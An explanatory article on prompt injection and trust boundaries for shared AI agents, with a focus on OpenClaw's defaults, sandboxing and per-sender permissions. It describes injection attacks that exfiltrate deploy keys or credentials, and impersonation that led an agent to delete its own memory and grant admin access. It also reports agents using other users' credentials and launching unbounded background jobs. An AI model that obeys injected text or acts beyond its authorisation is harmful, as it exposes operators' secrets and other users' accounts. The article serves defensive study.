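# Sandboxing and Trust Boundaries for AI Agents on Shared Runtimes

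## What can an injected instruction do to an agent with a shell and a network connection?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so software carries out the model's outputs as actions. Many agents have a shell, a program that runs typed commands, which lets them read and change files, run tests and install software. A network connection lets them fetch web pages and send data to other machines. An agent's runtime is the set of processes, files, memory, credentials and network access it runs with. The operator is the person or team that configures the agent and controls the machine it runs on.

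An agent reads text from many sources, including messages from colleagues, web pages, documents, and email from strangers. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs part of a visitor's input as a command.

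Model developers train models to resist injected instructions, with growing success. A second line of defence assumes that some injections will still work and limits the damage. Its main tool is the sandbox, an enforced limit on the files, system calls and network connections available to a process, but it also includes separate runtimes, permissions and rules on outgoing traffic. How much protection these limits must provide depends on what a successful injection can do and how often injections succeed.

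### The agent loop

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) describes the agent loop in OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that people run on their own machines, and in related agents. An event, usually a chat message or a scheduled job, starts the loop. A gateway process receives messages, checks whether the sender may talk to the agent, and passes work to it. The runtime then builds a system prompt from the session's history, any relevant stored memory and the descriptions of the available tools. It puts the system prompt and the user's request at the head of a message list and sends the list to the model.

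The model returns text. If the text is a tool call, the runtime parses it, runs the tool, appends the result to the same list and calls the model again on the longer list. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the runtime reaches its maximum number of steps. The model only produces requests, including requests to read or write files, and the runtime carries them out with whatever access it has.

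An attacker's text reaches the model when the runtime appends a tool result. When an agent opens an email, the runtime adds the body to the list that already holds the user's request, and the model chooses its next step based on the whole list. The model processes that list as one sequence of tokens, or fragments of text, and Willison argues that models cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from. The gateway's check doesn't help because it only examined the account that sent the chat message, not the sender of the email.

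Operators often add warnings to the system prompt, but Pirch and colleagues point out that these work only through the model, so later text in the context can override them. They examined four agents, including IronClaw, whose developers made security a main aim, and NemoClaw, Nvidia's wrapper for running an agent inside a secured runtime. All four put trusted and untrusted data in the same context. Programmers dealt with SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so the database never parses the data as a command. Nobody has found an equally dependable way to separate instructions from data for language models.

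An injection is direct when the attacker controls the prompt, and indirect when the attacker controls a file, web page, email or tool output that the agent reads later. Indirect injection scales well because one poisoned public page can affect every agent that processes it, and the attacker doesn't need to know who runs them. Jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to break its own rules, is a different problem. Willison complains that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss injection as an embarrassment for chatbot vendors.

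### From an untrusted source to a harmful action

*Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of teaching slides from the University of Texas, describes every such attack as a combination of an untrusted source, through which an attacker can influence the model, and a dangerous sink, a tool that can change or disclose something. Email, pull requests and web pages are sources, while the shell, the network, the code repository and cloud services are sinks. There should be a trust boundary between source and sink, where data or requests are checked because the two sides are not equally trusted. In an agent, trusted and untrusted text sit together in the model's context, and nothing there enforces the boundary between them.

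The slides illustrate the pair with a user who asks an assistant to summarise new mail. One message looks like a delivery notice but contains an instruction, invisible in the mail program, for the assistant to delete files. The user has made no mistake, since fetching and summarising mail are both routine.

Willison's "lethal trifecta" for data theft is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can exfiltrate data, which means moving it to where an attacker can read it. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. A single tool can combine all three. GitHub's connector for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for attaching tools to models, could read public issues that anyone can file, read private repositories, and open pull requests that carried the private material out.

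Researchers reported the same pattern in Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitLab's Duo in the weeks before Willison's June 2025 post, which lists more than a dozen earlier cases. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route the data left by. The fixes did not make the models immune to injected instructions, and an operator who later combines tools from several vendors can open a new route that none of those vendors controls.

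The trifecta concerns disclosure, so an agent that lacks one of its ingredients can still do harm. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained to find injection weaknesses and then aimed at an AI-run vending machine in its own office. The attacker got the agent to cut the price of one item to $0.50, list an expensive new item at the same price and cancel another customer's order. It did not need to extract any secrets, because the agent misused powers that its operators had given it on purpose. Such damage can often be reversed, for example by restoring deleted files from a backup, whereas a key can't be recalled once an attacker has a copy.

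### One email and a deploy key

Suppose a team keeps a shared assistant in its chat. The assistant has a shell, a copy of the company's code repository, web access and a deploy key, a secret that lets its holder release code to the company's servers. An administrator, a developer and an outside contractor can all message it. It also reads the customer support mailbox, which accepts mail from anyone. The assistant's normal setup therefore has all three elements of the trifecta.

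One morning a complaint arrives about a late invoice. Below it the attacker has added a paragraph for the assistant, with an instruction to read the deploy key and post it to an outside address. The developer asks for a summary of the overnight mail. Before the attacker holds a usable key, all of the following must happen:

1. The assistant opens the email, and the text enters the model's context.
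2. The model treats the paragraph as an instruction and proposes an action.
3. The runtime carries the action out, which means that no rule, classifier or human approval stops it.
4. The process that runs the command can read the key.
5. The network lets a connection to the attacker's address through, with the key in it.
6. The key still works when the attacker tries it.

The probability of the loss is the product of the probabilities of these steps, each conditional on the earlier ones succeeding. Training the model lowers the second factor. Keeping the key out of the runtime sets the fourth to zero for that key, no matter how persuasive the email is, and a rule that refuses connections to unknown addresses sets the fifth to zero if it has no gaps. *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* describes a very similar attack, with the instruction placed in a code change under review. A saved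 checkpoint offers no protection against this attack, and a permission prompt helps only if somebody reads it. File limits stop the agent from reading the key, and network limits stop it from sending the key out.

That calculation covers only one path. A second email might ask the assistant to slip a change into the repository, which requires neither the key nor an unfamiliar address. A cruder measure, the blast radius, is therefore useful. It is everything an agent could damage or disclose if an attacker fully controlled it, regardless of how often injections succeed. This assistant's blast radius includes the repository, the production servers that the key opens, the customers' mail, and whatever the three colleagues have told the assistant.

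Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, also separates risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Anthropic reports that training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the potential damage grows with every new capability and permission. A year earlier, the company would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but such access is now routine there.

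### What the attack-success figures measure

Models have become better at resisting prompt injection. In November 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% of the time with a hundred, in a test run by the security company Gray Swan. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 5 to 6% of the time after a hundred adaptive attempts on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark.

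The attacks were "adaptive" in the sense that expert attackers had refined them, though against earlier systems. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the test report that accompanies the model, Gray Swan selected them from an existing pool because they had worked on several models. Over 19 scenarios, the attacks succeeded against Opus 4.7 within a hundred attempts in 6.0% of cases when the model reasoned at length before answering and in 4.8% when it did not.

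If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.1% and n = 100, this is about 9.5%, well above the reported 5 to 6%. The gap suggests that the attempts are not independent, but rounding could also explain it. A true rate of 0.06% would round to 0.1% and give about 6% if the attempts were independent.

In a coding test in the same system card, Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 4.7 with extended reasoning, 2.34% of attempts succeeded. If each attempt had independently had that chance of success, Shade would have broken about 99% of the scenarios, but it broke 60%. This suggests that some scenarios are much easier to break than others. For example, if half of all scenarios were unbreakable and attempts on the other half succeeded 2% of the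 time, the average success rate would be 1%, but more attempts could never break more than half of the scenarios.

Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, let through 0.56% of Shade's attempts, about 45 out of 8,000. All the successful attempts fell within 13 of the 40 scenarios, where the rate was about 1.7%, three times the average. A deployment is a single scenario, and its operator can't know beforehand whether it is one of the more vulnerable ones, so the low average offers little reassurance. The single-attempt rate also understates exposure because attackers can try again.

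Anthropic has since replaced the older benchmark with one that Gray Swan built with the British and American government AI institutes and several developers. The table shows the new benchmark's results alongside those of the coding test. All the models used extended reasoning, and the Claude models ran without the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products.

| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Source |
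|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's newer benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's newer benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Shade, coding | 2.34% | 60% of scenarios, 200 attempts each | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Shade, coding | 7.03% | 57.5% of scenarios, 200 attempts each | Anthropic |
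| Claude Opus 5 | Shade, coding | 0.56% | 32.5% of scenarios, 200 attempts each | Anthropic |

A newer model can be more vulnerable to prompt injection than its predecessor. Moving an assistant from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have tripled its single-attempt attack success rate on the coding test, with no other change to its configuration. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes.

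An agent's measured failure rate depends as much on the choice of attacks as on the choice of model. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against 0.05% of its automated attacker's direct injections (Help Net Security, July 2026). In a comparison published by a competitor, Gray Swan's indirect attacks succeeded sixty times as often. OpenAI had been training its models on its automated attacker's output since GPT-5.3, which probably accounts for part of the difference. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a large set of attacks may consist of one attack repeated many times, and that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

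The best evidence for the model layer is a browser test of Opus 5, in which Anthropic ran 129 scenarios with ten attempts each. With its strongest safeguards on (a detector that inspects incoming tool results and a classifier that can block outgoing actions), no attack succeeded. Without them, attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios. The Decoder covered the result in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which also recalls OpenAI's admission the previous December that the problem may never go away entirely. Zero out of 129 is impressive, but it is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 2% of scenarios. The attacks also appear to be ones that professional red-teamers developed against Opus 4.7, in which case they did not target weaknesses specific to the new defences. PromptArmor, a security vendor that sells protection, claims in its undated *FrontierBreach* to have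 successfully attacked leading models from every provider.

Anthropic reasonably notes that the attacker in its adaptive tests optimises directly against the scenarios and gets many attempts, whereas a real attacker usually cannot see the target and risks detection with each try. This is less reassuring for the support mailbox, because an attacker can send a hundred emails for almost nothing and, if the team runs an open-source agent, can rehearse on a private copy first.

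Attackers who can converse with a model have a further advantage. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports on Cisco's tests of 15 commercial models with harmful requests. GPT-5.4's failure rate rose from the low single digits on one message to nearly 25% over several turns, and the Claude models' rates rose from similar levels to between 11 and 16%. The rates for Amazon's Nova models fell. These attacks came from the user's side of the conversation, so the results are of little use for judging the poisoned email but are more relevant to the contractor, who can reply to the model.

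### When the user delivers the attack

Every figure for indirect injection comes from cases where the attacker's instructions conflict with what the user wanted. Anthropic describes a controlled internal exercise from February 2026 that had no such conflict. One of its researchers sent an employee what looked like an ordinary request from a collaborator to run something, with a prompt ready to paste into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt included an instruction, placed among routine setup steps, to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. The employee pasted it. Claude completed the exfiltration in 24 of 25 runs of that prompt.

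Anthropic classes this as a direct injection because the instructions came through the user, not through a tool result. Its model-level defences judge actions against the user's intent. A classifier can check whether an action departs from what the user requested, but here the user had unknowingly requested the theft. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. The exercise shows that a model that rarely fails tests of indirect injection can fail almost every time when a trusted user passes on the attacker's instructions. Twenty-five runs of one prompt do not establish a general rate, and the exercise does not show how many employees would fall for the email.

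In the team's chat, the developer might paste in a customer's "steps to reproduce the bug". The message then reaches the agent from the developer's account, although someone else wrote the steps. This makes the second of the six steps to the loss of the deploy key close to certain. According to Anthropic, the only defence that holds in such a case is an environment that uses file limits to keep the credentials out of reach and network rules to block the transfer, whatever the reason for it.

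After the exercise, Anthropic's staff shared the working prompt in the company's Slack to discuss it, until someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. They then added a marker string to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

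## What do people share when they share one agent?

An agent that reads a company's Slack takes in text from everyone who can post there. Its runtime is mixed-trust, meaning that it serves people or takes in content with different levels of trust. The team's assistant also has a mixed-trust runtime, because colleagues, a contractor and customers all supply text to it. The gateway identifies each request only by its sender, the account that sent the message.

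People who share an agent share more than conversations. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep state between tasks. It lists memories, permissions, credentials, unfinished tasks and the conditions that trigger an action among the things that persist. It finds that researchers have paid more attention to accumulating and retrieving this state than to controlling or undoing it.

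### What a shared runtime holds in common

The runtime carries out every request with its own tool authority, whoever makes it. The team's assistant can release code, so the contractor can release code by asking it to, even though nobody gave the contractor that right. The contractor needs no exploit or injected text to do this. Per-sender rules can limit what each person may request, if something other than the model enforces them.

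Shared credentials can also make one person appear responsible for work done for another. If the developer once saved a personal access token in a file on the assistant's machine and the assistant uses it for the contractor's task, the code-hosting service records the developer as the author of the assistant's actions. The judging rubric in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) therefore lets an agent come across a colleague's token and mention it to the user, but the agent fails if it uses that token without authorisation after the service has rejected its own. An agent may also use a credential days after finding it. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sees administrator credentials while debugging a database and reuses them four days later for an unrelated check. Benchmarks that clear the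 agent's memory between tasks cannot detect this delayed reuse.

Shared files let one person change what the agent does for another. The contractor might edit a test script for a good reason, and the next day the developer asks the agent to run the tests. The agent runs the edited script with access to everything in the runtime. The contractor can also use the agent to access a customer list that the administrator exported last week, unless file permissions or a sandbox prevent it.

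When two people share a conversation transcript, the model's context includes the first person's messages when it answers the second. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes the resulting leaks partly to training, since most models learn from conversations with a single user and do not learn to track who may see what. It cites tests by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which models summarising meetings with several participants leaked private information at rates of roughly 40%, despite explicit privacy instructions in the prompt.

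Long-term memory consists of notes that the agent writes for use in later conversations. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a research group whose agent saves one member's crystallography methods to a shared playbook. When another member later asks what the group is working on, the agent's summary reveals the first member's unpublished project. In a test reported in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026), agents sometimes stored a user's claim in more confident words than the user had chosen. The contractor's guess about the release procedure could therefore reach the administrator as a fact, and the agent can store an attacker's injected text in the same way.

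A scheduled task acts on one person's request later, when nobody may be watching. If the contractor sets up a nightly job, it can keep running after the contract ends, with whatever authority the assistant has by then. Ding and colleagues describe the same problem with cached credentials, which can grant access long after the user meant it to lapse.

### OpenClaw's trust model

OpenClaw's maintainers say openly that its users share most of these things. Its self-hosted gateway connects chat services to one or more agents and holds their configuration and credentials. As of September 2026, OpenClaw's *Security trust model* allows one trust boundary per gateway, containing either a single operator or a team whose members trust each other. Everyone who can message a tool-enabled agent shares its authority. The maintainers do not support mutually hostile users on one gateway and tell operators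 to run a separate gateway for each tenant.

The gateway assigns each message to a session, which is a conversation with its own history. Each session is identified by a key, which does not authorise anything. Anyone who wants to use the gateway's own interface must pass a separate check, such as a password or a registered device, and the gateway then treats them as a trusted operator. Operators can give teammates named roles that limit what their connections may do, but OpenClaw's maintainers regard these roles as guardrails for collaboration and do not claim that they isolate users from each other.

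The defaults follow from this model. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* covers sandboxing and host commands, OpenClaw's *Security* covers who can reach the agent, and OpenClaw's *Session Management* covers how messages become conversations.

| Setting | Default | Date of the documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct message from an unknown sender | Most channels reply with a pairing code and do not process the message | October 2026 |
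| Group chats | Only groups on an allowlist, usually when someone mentions the agent | October 2026 |
| Messages to other conversations and chat services | Allowed for agents with the message tool | October 2026 |
| Direct messages from different people | One shared session | April 2026 |
| Sessions that an unsandboxed agent can read | All sessions on the gateway | September 2026 |
| Messages between agents | On | September 2026 |
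| Sandboxing | Off | September 2026 |
| Shell commands | Run on the gateway's machine without approval | September 2026 |

In February 2026, OpenClaw's documentation described a default that limited each session to its own history and that of the sessions it had started. By September, the default let any unsandboxed agent with tools list, read, search and message every agent's sessions, including other users' transcripts. Sandboxed sessions keep the narrower view. Sandboxing the contractor's sessions would therefore stop them from reading the administrator's conversations, but an unsandboxed agent working for the administrator could still read the contractor's. Operators can restrict visibility to one agent or one session.

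According to OpenClaw's June 2026 documentation, the gateway labels messages sent from one session to another as not coming from the user. The label has an effect only if the model acts on it, as with the system-prompt warnings that Pirch and colleagues criticised.

Because direct messages share a session by default, the model may answer Bob from Alice's earlier messages, as the documentation explains. OpenClaw's local setup routine separates conversations by channel and sender if the operator has not chosen a setting, so the shared default mainly affects gateways that people configure in other ways. Separate conversations still run on the same machine with the same credentials, and the agent in one can read the others through the session tools unless the operator changes this.

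### Does prompt injection alone count as a vulnerability?

OpenClaw's maintainers close reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack also bypasses a policy, an authentication check or a sandbox. They also reject reports that depend on hostile users sharing one gateway, or that cite only the default visibility between sessions as the flaw. In their experience, most failures are cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked". They advise operators to decide first who may talk to the agent, then where it may act, and to assume that an attacker can manipulate the model.

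This is a sensible way to sort bug reports. The maintainers do not train the models and cannot patch a model's tendency to follow injected text. A report that a model obeyed a hostile web page does not contradict their documentation, but a command that escapes a sandbox shows that the software does not work as documented.

The rule is much less useful for judging whether an installation is safe. With sandboxing off and no approval required for commands, the poisoned email can get the agent to run shell commands without bypassing any boundary. The maintainers would then treat the theft of the deploy key as only a prompt injection and close the report. OpenClaw's security overview calls the defaults conservative, which is fair for the settings that control who can reach the agent, but the settings that control what the agent can do once someone has reached it are permissive.

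The trust model also covers only people who can message the agent, so it leaves out the author of a customer email. Even for direct senders, mutual trust is a strong assumption. OpenClaw has settings for multiple senders, group chats and named operator roles, so its maintainers clearly expect teams to use it. A few of its workspace channels admit every workspace member by default. Nobody appears to have measured how many teams connect contractors or customer mail to a gateway with the default settings.

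An operator can apply the model by asking, for each person whose text reaches the agent, whether they would give that person a terminal on the gateway's machine. For this team, the answer is yes for the administrator, probably yes for the developer, doubtful for the contractor and no for the customers, so by OpenClaw's standard the team needs more than one trust boundary.

### Contamination without an attacker

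Colleagues who trust each other can still harm each other through a shared agent. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what they call unintentional cross-user contamination, in which an agent saves an instruction that suits one person's task and later applies it to someone else's. In their opening example, a user explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. A later user asks for last year's patient count, meaning the calendar year, and gets a wrong number with no sign that anything has changed.

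The researchers wrote 34 such conventions by hand and paired each with up to three later tasks on a related subject. They kept only tasks that the agent, running on GPT-4o, solved without the convention, and ran each pair three times. One agent, EHRAgent, writes code to query hospital databases and reuses earlier solutions from a shared memory. The other works in a simulated Slack workspace and keeps everyone's conversation history in its context. The earlier user's convention changed the result in 60% and 71% of runs on two hospital databases and in 57% of runs on Slack.

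In one Slack case, a user accepted the agent's explanation that the general channel was only for official announcements. Another user later asked the agent to post a survey in the channel with the most members, which was the general channel. The agent posted it elsewhere, which halved the survey's reach.

The researchers chose pairs that were likely to interfere, so these rates do not estimate how often colleagues interfere with each other in ordinary work. GPT-4o is also an old model, and the study does not show whether newer ones do better. Contamination can be hard to notice. On one of the hospital databases, 98% of the failures were confident wrong answers and 2% were missing answers.

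Yang and colleagues tested one fix, a model that rewrites each interaction before the agent saves it. The rewriter removes personal preferences and local conventions, and saves nothing if it cannot separate them from the reusable content. Contamination on Slack fell from 57% to 6%. On the hospital databases it fell only from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41%, because the rewriter cleaned the text of each memory but not the code saved with it. A rounding rule or a date condition stayed in the saved code, and the agent copied it. Conventions about the whole method of working were the hardest to remove, since they shape the entire program rather than a single line.

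A coding assistant routinely saves scripts, so the hospital results are closer to the team's situation. The researchers suggest recording which user and task each saved item came from, checking it again before another user's task relies on it, and writing fresh code from a cleaned description. They did not test these measures. Deleting a bad entry later may not be enough. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment on skills that an agent distils from its past work, in which removing the harmful originals recovered little of the lost performance. Removing everything derived from them recovered more, but not all of it.

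### One user's account, another user's task

An agent can misapply authority as well as information. A program that uses one person's authority to act for another is called a confused deputy, a term from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) measured how often this happens when an agent keeps many users' logins in one memory. The study used AppWorld, a set of simulated apps where an agent can log into and change the accounts of 99 invented users.

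The study separates exposure (E), in which another user's credential reaches the prompt, from behaviour (B), in which the agent acts with it, and state (S), in which the other user's account changes. In AppWorld each event requires the one before it, so the probability of harm is a product:

P(S) = P(E) × P(B | E) × P(S | B)

The pool held 763 past logins, and the search put five notes into each prompt. Another user's credential appeared for 84.7% of the apps the tasks required. Across 54 ways of writing and searching the notes, this figure ranged from 28.9% to 99.6%, and only splitting the pool by user removed the exposure.

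Agents rarely acted on these credentials. DeepSeek 4.1 Flash used another user's account in none of 60 tasks when the notes described earlier work, and in three of 60 when the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in none of 30 tasks with the logins presented that second way. Zero in 60 is still compatible with a true rate of about 5%, which would be high for an assistant that handles requests all day.

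The researchers then built a worst case. They replaced the requester's own login for one app with another user's valid login, worded as if it were the requester's record. Each of the seven models tested used the wrong account in 28 to 33 of 35 runs (80 to 94%), and changed the victim's account in 4 to 15 of those runs. DeepSeek used the wrong account in 31 of 35 runs and changed the victim's account in 10 of those 31, so its three factors (1, 31/35 and 10/31) multiply to a harm rate of about 29%.

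This arrangement is less artificial than it looks. In the shared pool, the search returned only other people's notes for 79.5% of the required apps, so the requester's own login was usually missing. The unusual features are the single candidate and that candidate's wording.

Ordinary tests can miss the harm. Across three of the models, 29 runs passed AppWorld's official check while using another person's account. In one, DeepSeek ignored a tag with the owner's name and bought earbuds with that person's saved card. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) introduces a benchmark that separately tests what an agent's memory retains and leaks, because checks of task success don't measure this either.

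So and colleagues compared several fixes. The table shows how many of 35 runs ended with the agent acting in the wrong account.

| What the agent had in its prompt | DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Another user's login as a record, no owner named | 31 | 31 |
| That record plus the requester's own login | 1 | 0 |
| That record plus an instruction to use only the requester's credentials | 13 | 25 |
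| Record with the owner's name at the end | 23 | 28 |
| Record with the owner's name at the start | 4 | 3 |
| Narrative note, no owner named | 9 | 20 |
| Narrative note that names the owner | 0 | 1 |
| Record that wrongly names the requester as owner | 32 | 30 |

Across all seven models on an earlier set of tasks, naming the owner in otherwise identical narrative notes reduced misuse from 92 of 305 runs to 1. Four models accounted for almost all of this improvement because the other three seldom acted on either version of the notes. However, when the memory held only the requester's own logins, each model completed three to five fewer tasks with narrative notes that named the owner.

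The fix also depends on the name being right, because a record that wrongly named the requester was as dangerous as one with no name. When the prompt contained an unverified claim that pointed to a named person's account, DeepSeek acted in that account in 9 of 10 runs and Sonnet in 8. The contractor could make such a claim in one chat message. Guessing the owner afterwards also works poorly. A model given the list of users identified the owner of 69% of unnamed notes, and of none when the usernames were phone numbers. So and colleagues therefore recommend that the software record the owner from an authenticated session when it writes the note, and that operators do this in addition to keeping a separate store for each user.

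### Pooled memory

Agents commonly search memory by converting text into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and picking the entries closest to the request. Closeness doesn't depend on who owns an entry, so if several users' memories are stored in one pool, the best match for one user's question may be another user's private note.

MemLeak, a 2026 study by Mudgal and colleagues, examines this kind of leak in services that host memory for many users. Lin and colleagues report that the study traced the leak to retrieval from the pool and that each of its three fixes blocked the leak. The users were synthetic, and Lin and colleagues give no leak rates, so the result supports the mechanism but doesn't show how often deployed agents leak.

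Products differ in where they apply the user's identity. According to *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), ChatGPT and Claude tie each memory to the authenticated account. Mem0, a memory system for agents, keeps all entries in the same physical store and filters each search by user. This protects users only if every search applies the filter. AgentMemory, another memory product, failed the user isolation test in *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026), and a later bug report identified a missing filter in its shared search path. Separating memories by account would not help the three colleagues if they all reach the model through the assistant's single account.

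Giving up shared memory reduces leaks but makes agents less effective. In *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for agents that serve several users, a design with a shared store raised the completeness of the agents' work from 58.9% to 65.5% and roughly halved the messages they exchanged. It also raised the rate at which the wrong party could see information from 11.0% to 36.5%. With private memory, the rate was 10.1%. Privacy instructions alone did not eliminate the leaks.

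Labelling each memory with a user's name only partly solves the problem, because the same person belongs to several audiences. The developer might tell the assistant in private that the company plans to end the contractor's contract, and also discuss the release schedule in a group chat that includes the contractor. Both memories would carry the developer's name, so when the developer next writes in the group chat, a search limited to that name can bring up the private one. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes keeping one shared store but restricting each memory to its own audience. According to the paper, self-hosted personal agents such as OpenClaw keep one global store and control only who may join the conversation.

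## Can an agent's permissions depend on who sent the message?

Controlling only who can join a conversation is too coarse when the team wants the contractor to ask the assistant questions about the code but not release code through it. Sender-specific permissions give each sender a different set of tools on the same agent. They can stop the contractor from requesting a release if software outside the model establishes who is asking and what that person may do. They protect much less against the customer's email, because the agent may read text that the sender didn't write while answering the sender's message.

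### When the model judges who is asking

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes an experiment from February 2026 in which agents had to work out for themselves whom to obey. Six agents ran on OpenClaw, with shells, persistent memory, email and accounts on the chat service Discord. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The person who set up each agent was its owner, and everyone else counted as a non-owner. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to break them.

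The researchers say they did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, which warn against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent. They removed all restrictions on tools and let the agents rewrite their own instructions. They also did not try to estimate failure rates, since one counterexample is enough to prove that a weakness exists. The study therefore shows what can go wrong in a permissive installation, but it does not measure how often such failures would occur in a careful one.

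The agents did most of what non-owners asked. The two Claude agents listed files, transferred data and ran commands for a researcher without their owner's consent. Ash, one of the Kimi agents, gave a list of 124 emails to a researcher who claimed to be short of time, then gave him the text of nine. Most of the 124 had nothing to do with him. Another agent refused a direct request for a Social Security number contained in an email. When the same person asked for the full email, the agent sent it without removing the number or the bank details.

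In the most serious case, a researcher changed his Discord display name to match that of Ash's owner. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash noticed that the account's user ID had not changed and refused him. The researcher then opened a private channel under the same display name, where Ash had no record of the earlier exchange. This time the agent accepted him as the owner, deleted its memory and configuration files, and gave him administrative access. His user ID differed from the owner's in both channels, but no software compared the two.

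Several other attempts failed. The agents refused to hand over their configuration files and recognised at least one other social engineering attempt. Ash also refused to delete its whole memory file, despite sustained pressure from someone who claimed the agent had violated his privacy. The models had some resistance to manipulation, but it depended on the wording of the request and on which conversation was in the context.

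### Four steps outside the model

A sender-specific permission takes the decision away from the model. It needs four steps:

1. **Authenticate the account.** The gateway learns which account sent the message, either from the chat service or from a cryptographic signature. It needs an identifier that the sender cannot change.
2. **Bind the identity to the turn.** A turn is the agent's work from one incoming message to its reply. The gateway records who started it, and no later text in the context can alter that record.
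3. **Select the tools.** The runtime offers the model only the tools that this sender may use.
4. **Check each call.** When the model requests a tool, software compares the tool and its arguments with the sender's permissions before anything runs.

The final check is still necessary when a tool is hidden from the model, because the model can try to call a tool that the runtime never offered or pass a harmful argument to a permitted one. For example, permission to fetch web pages covers both the company's documentation and an attacker's server unless a rule distinguishes them.

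### OpenClaw's rules for each sender

OpenClaw mostly relies on the chat service to identify accounts. According to *Access control and allowlists* in OpenClaw's 2026 documentation, strangers by default receive a pairing code that expires after an hour, and the agent ignores their messages until the operator approves the code. An operator can instead admit only listed accounts, admit everyone or turn direct messages off. Approval for direct messages does not extend to group chats, which have their own lists.

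OpenClaw's *Groups* explains how an operator can deny the shell to everyone in a group chat and then restore it for one account. If several rules could apply, OpenClaw looks for a rule about this sender in this group, then a rule for the whole group, then a sender rule in the defaults for all groups, and finally the general default. A ban in the agent's overall policy overrides all of these, so the team could leave the shell available there, deny it in the shared chat, and restore it only for the administrator.

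A rule can identify the sender by account ID, phone number, handle or display name. A rule that relies on the display name has the same weakness that the researcher exploited in Ash's private channel. OpenClaw's lists of permitted senders on Telegram avoid this problem because they accept only numeric account IDs.

Some limits apply whatever the operator configures. OpenClaw's *Hardened baselines* states that non-owners cannot use the job-scheduling or gateway-control tools in turns started from chat. This stops the contractor from setting up a nightly job with the scheduler, but the contractor may not need it if those turns also include a shell. When a non-owner asked the agent Ash to keep monitoring a file, Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition.

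Per-sender rules also depend on who can edit the lists behind them. OpenClaw required administrator rights to change its allowlists. OSV's *CVE-2026-35621* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a command that did not recheck those rights when a request came from inside the gateway, so a client with lesser rights could change who was allowed to message the agent. The flaw affected versions before 2026.3.24.

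Vulners' *OpenClaw's elevated allowFrom accepted broader identity signals than specified within sender-scoped authorization* reproduces an advisory about another flaw, in how OpenClaw checked senders against the list of people who may use elevated tools. In some configurations, the gateway accepted weaker evidence of identity than the maintainers had intended. The maintainers changed the default to match the sender's own identity, and operators must now opt in to matching on details that can change.

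### aiAuthZ and the separate authorisation service

OpenClaw stores its rules on the gateway's machine. Because the agent's shell also runs there by default, an injected command could change the rules. *AIAUTHZ* (Kodathala, 2026) proposes a service, aiAuthZ, that makes permission decisions on a separate machine, for which the agent has no credentials.

Each user has a secret key and one of four roles: owner, member, guest or system. For every message, the user's software computes a signature from the key and five items: the user's identifier, the session's identifier, a hash (a fixed-length fingerprint) of the text, a random number and the time. By default, the service accepts a message only if its timestamp is within five minutes of the current time. It also rejects any message whose random number it has seen before, so an attacker cannot capture a valid message and send it again. The first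 valid message ties the session to its sender, and the service then rejects messages from anyone else in that session.

When the model requests a tool, the runtime forwards the request with the identifier of the latest verified message. The service then looks up the sender in its own records. The runtime's own credential identifies only the runtime, and the service does not accept the runtime's claim about which user is active. Writing "the owner has approved this" in a message does not change the sender's role, because the role comes from the key.

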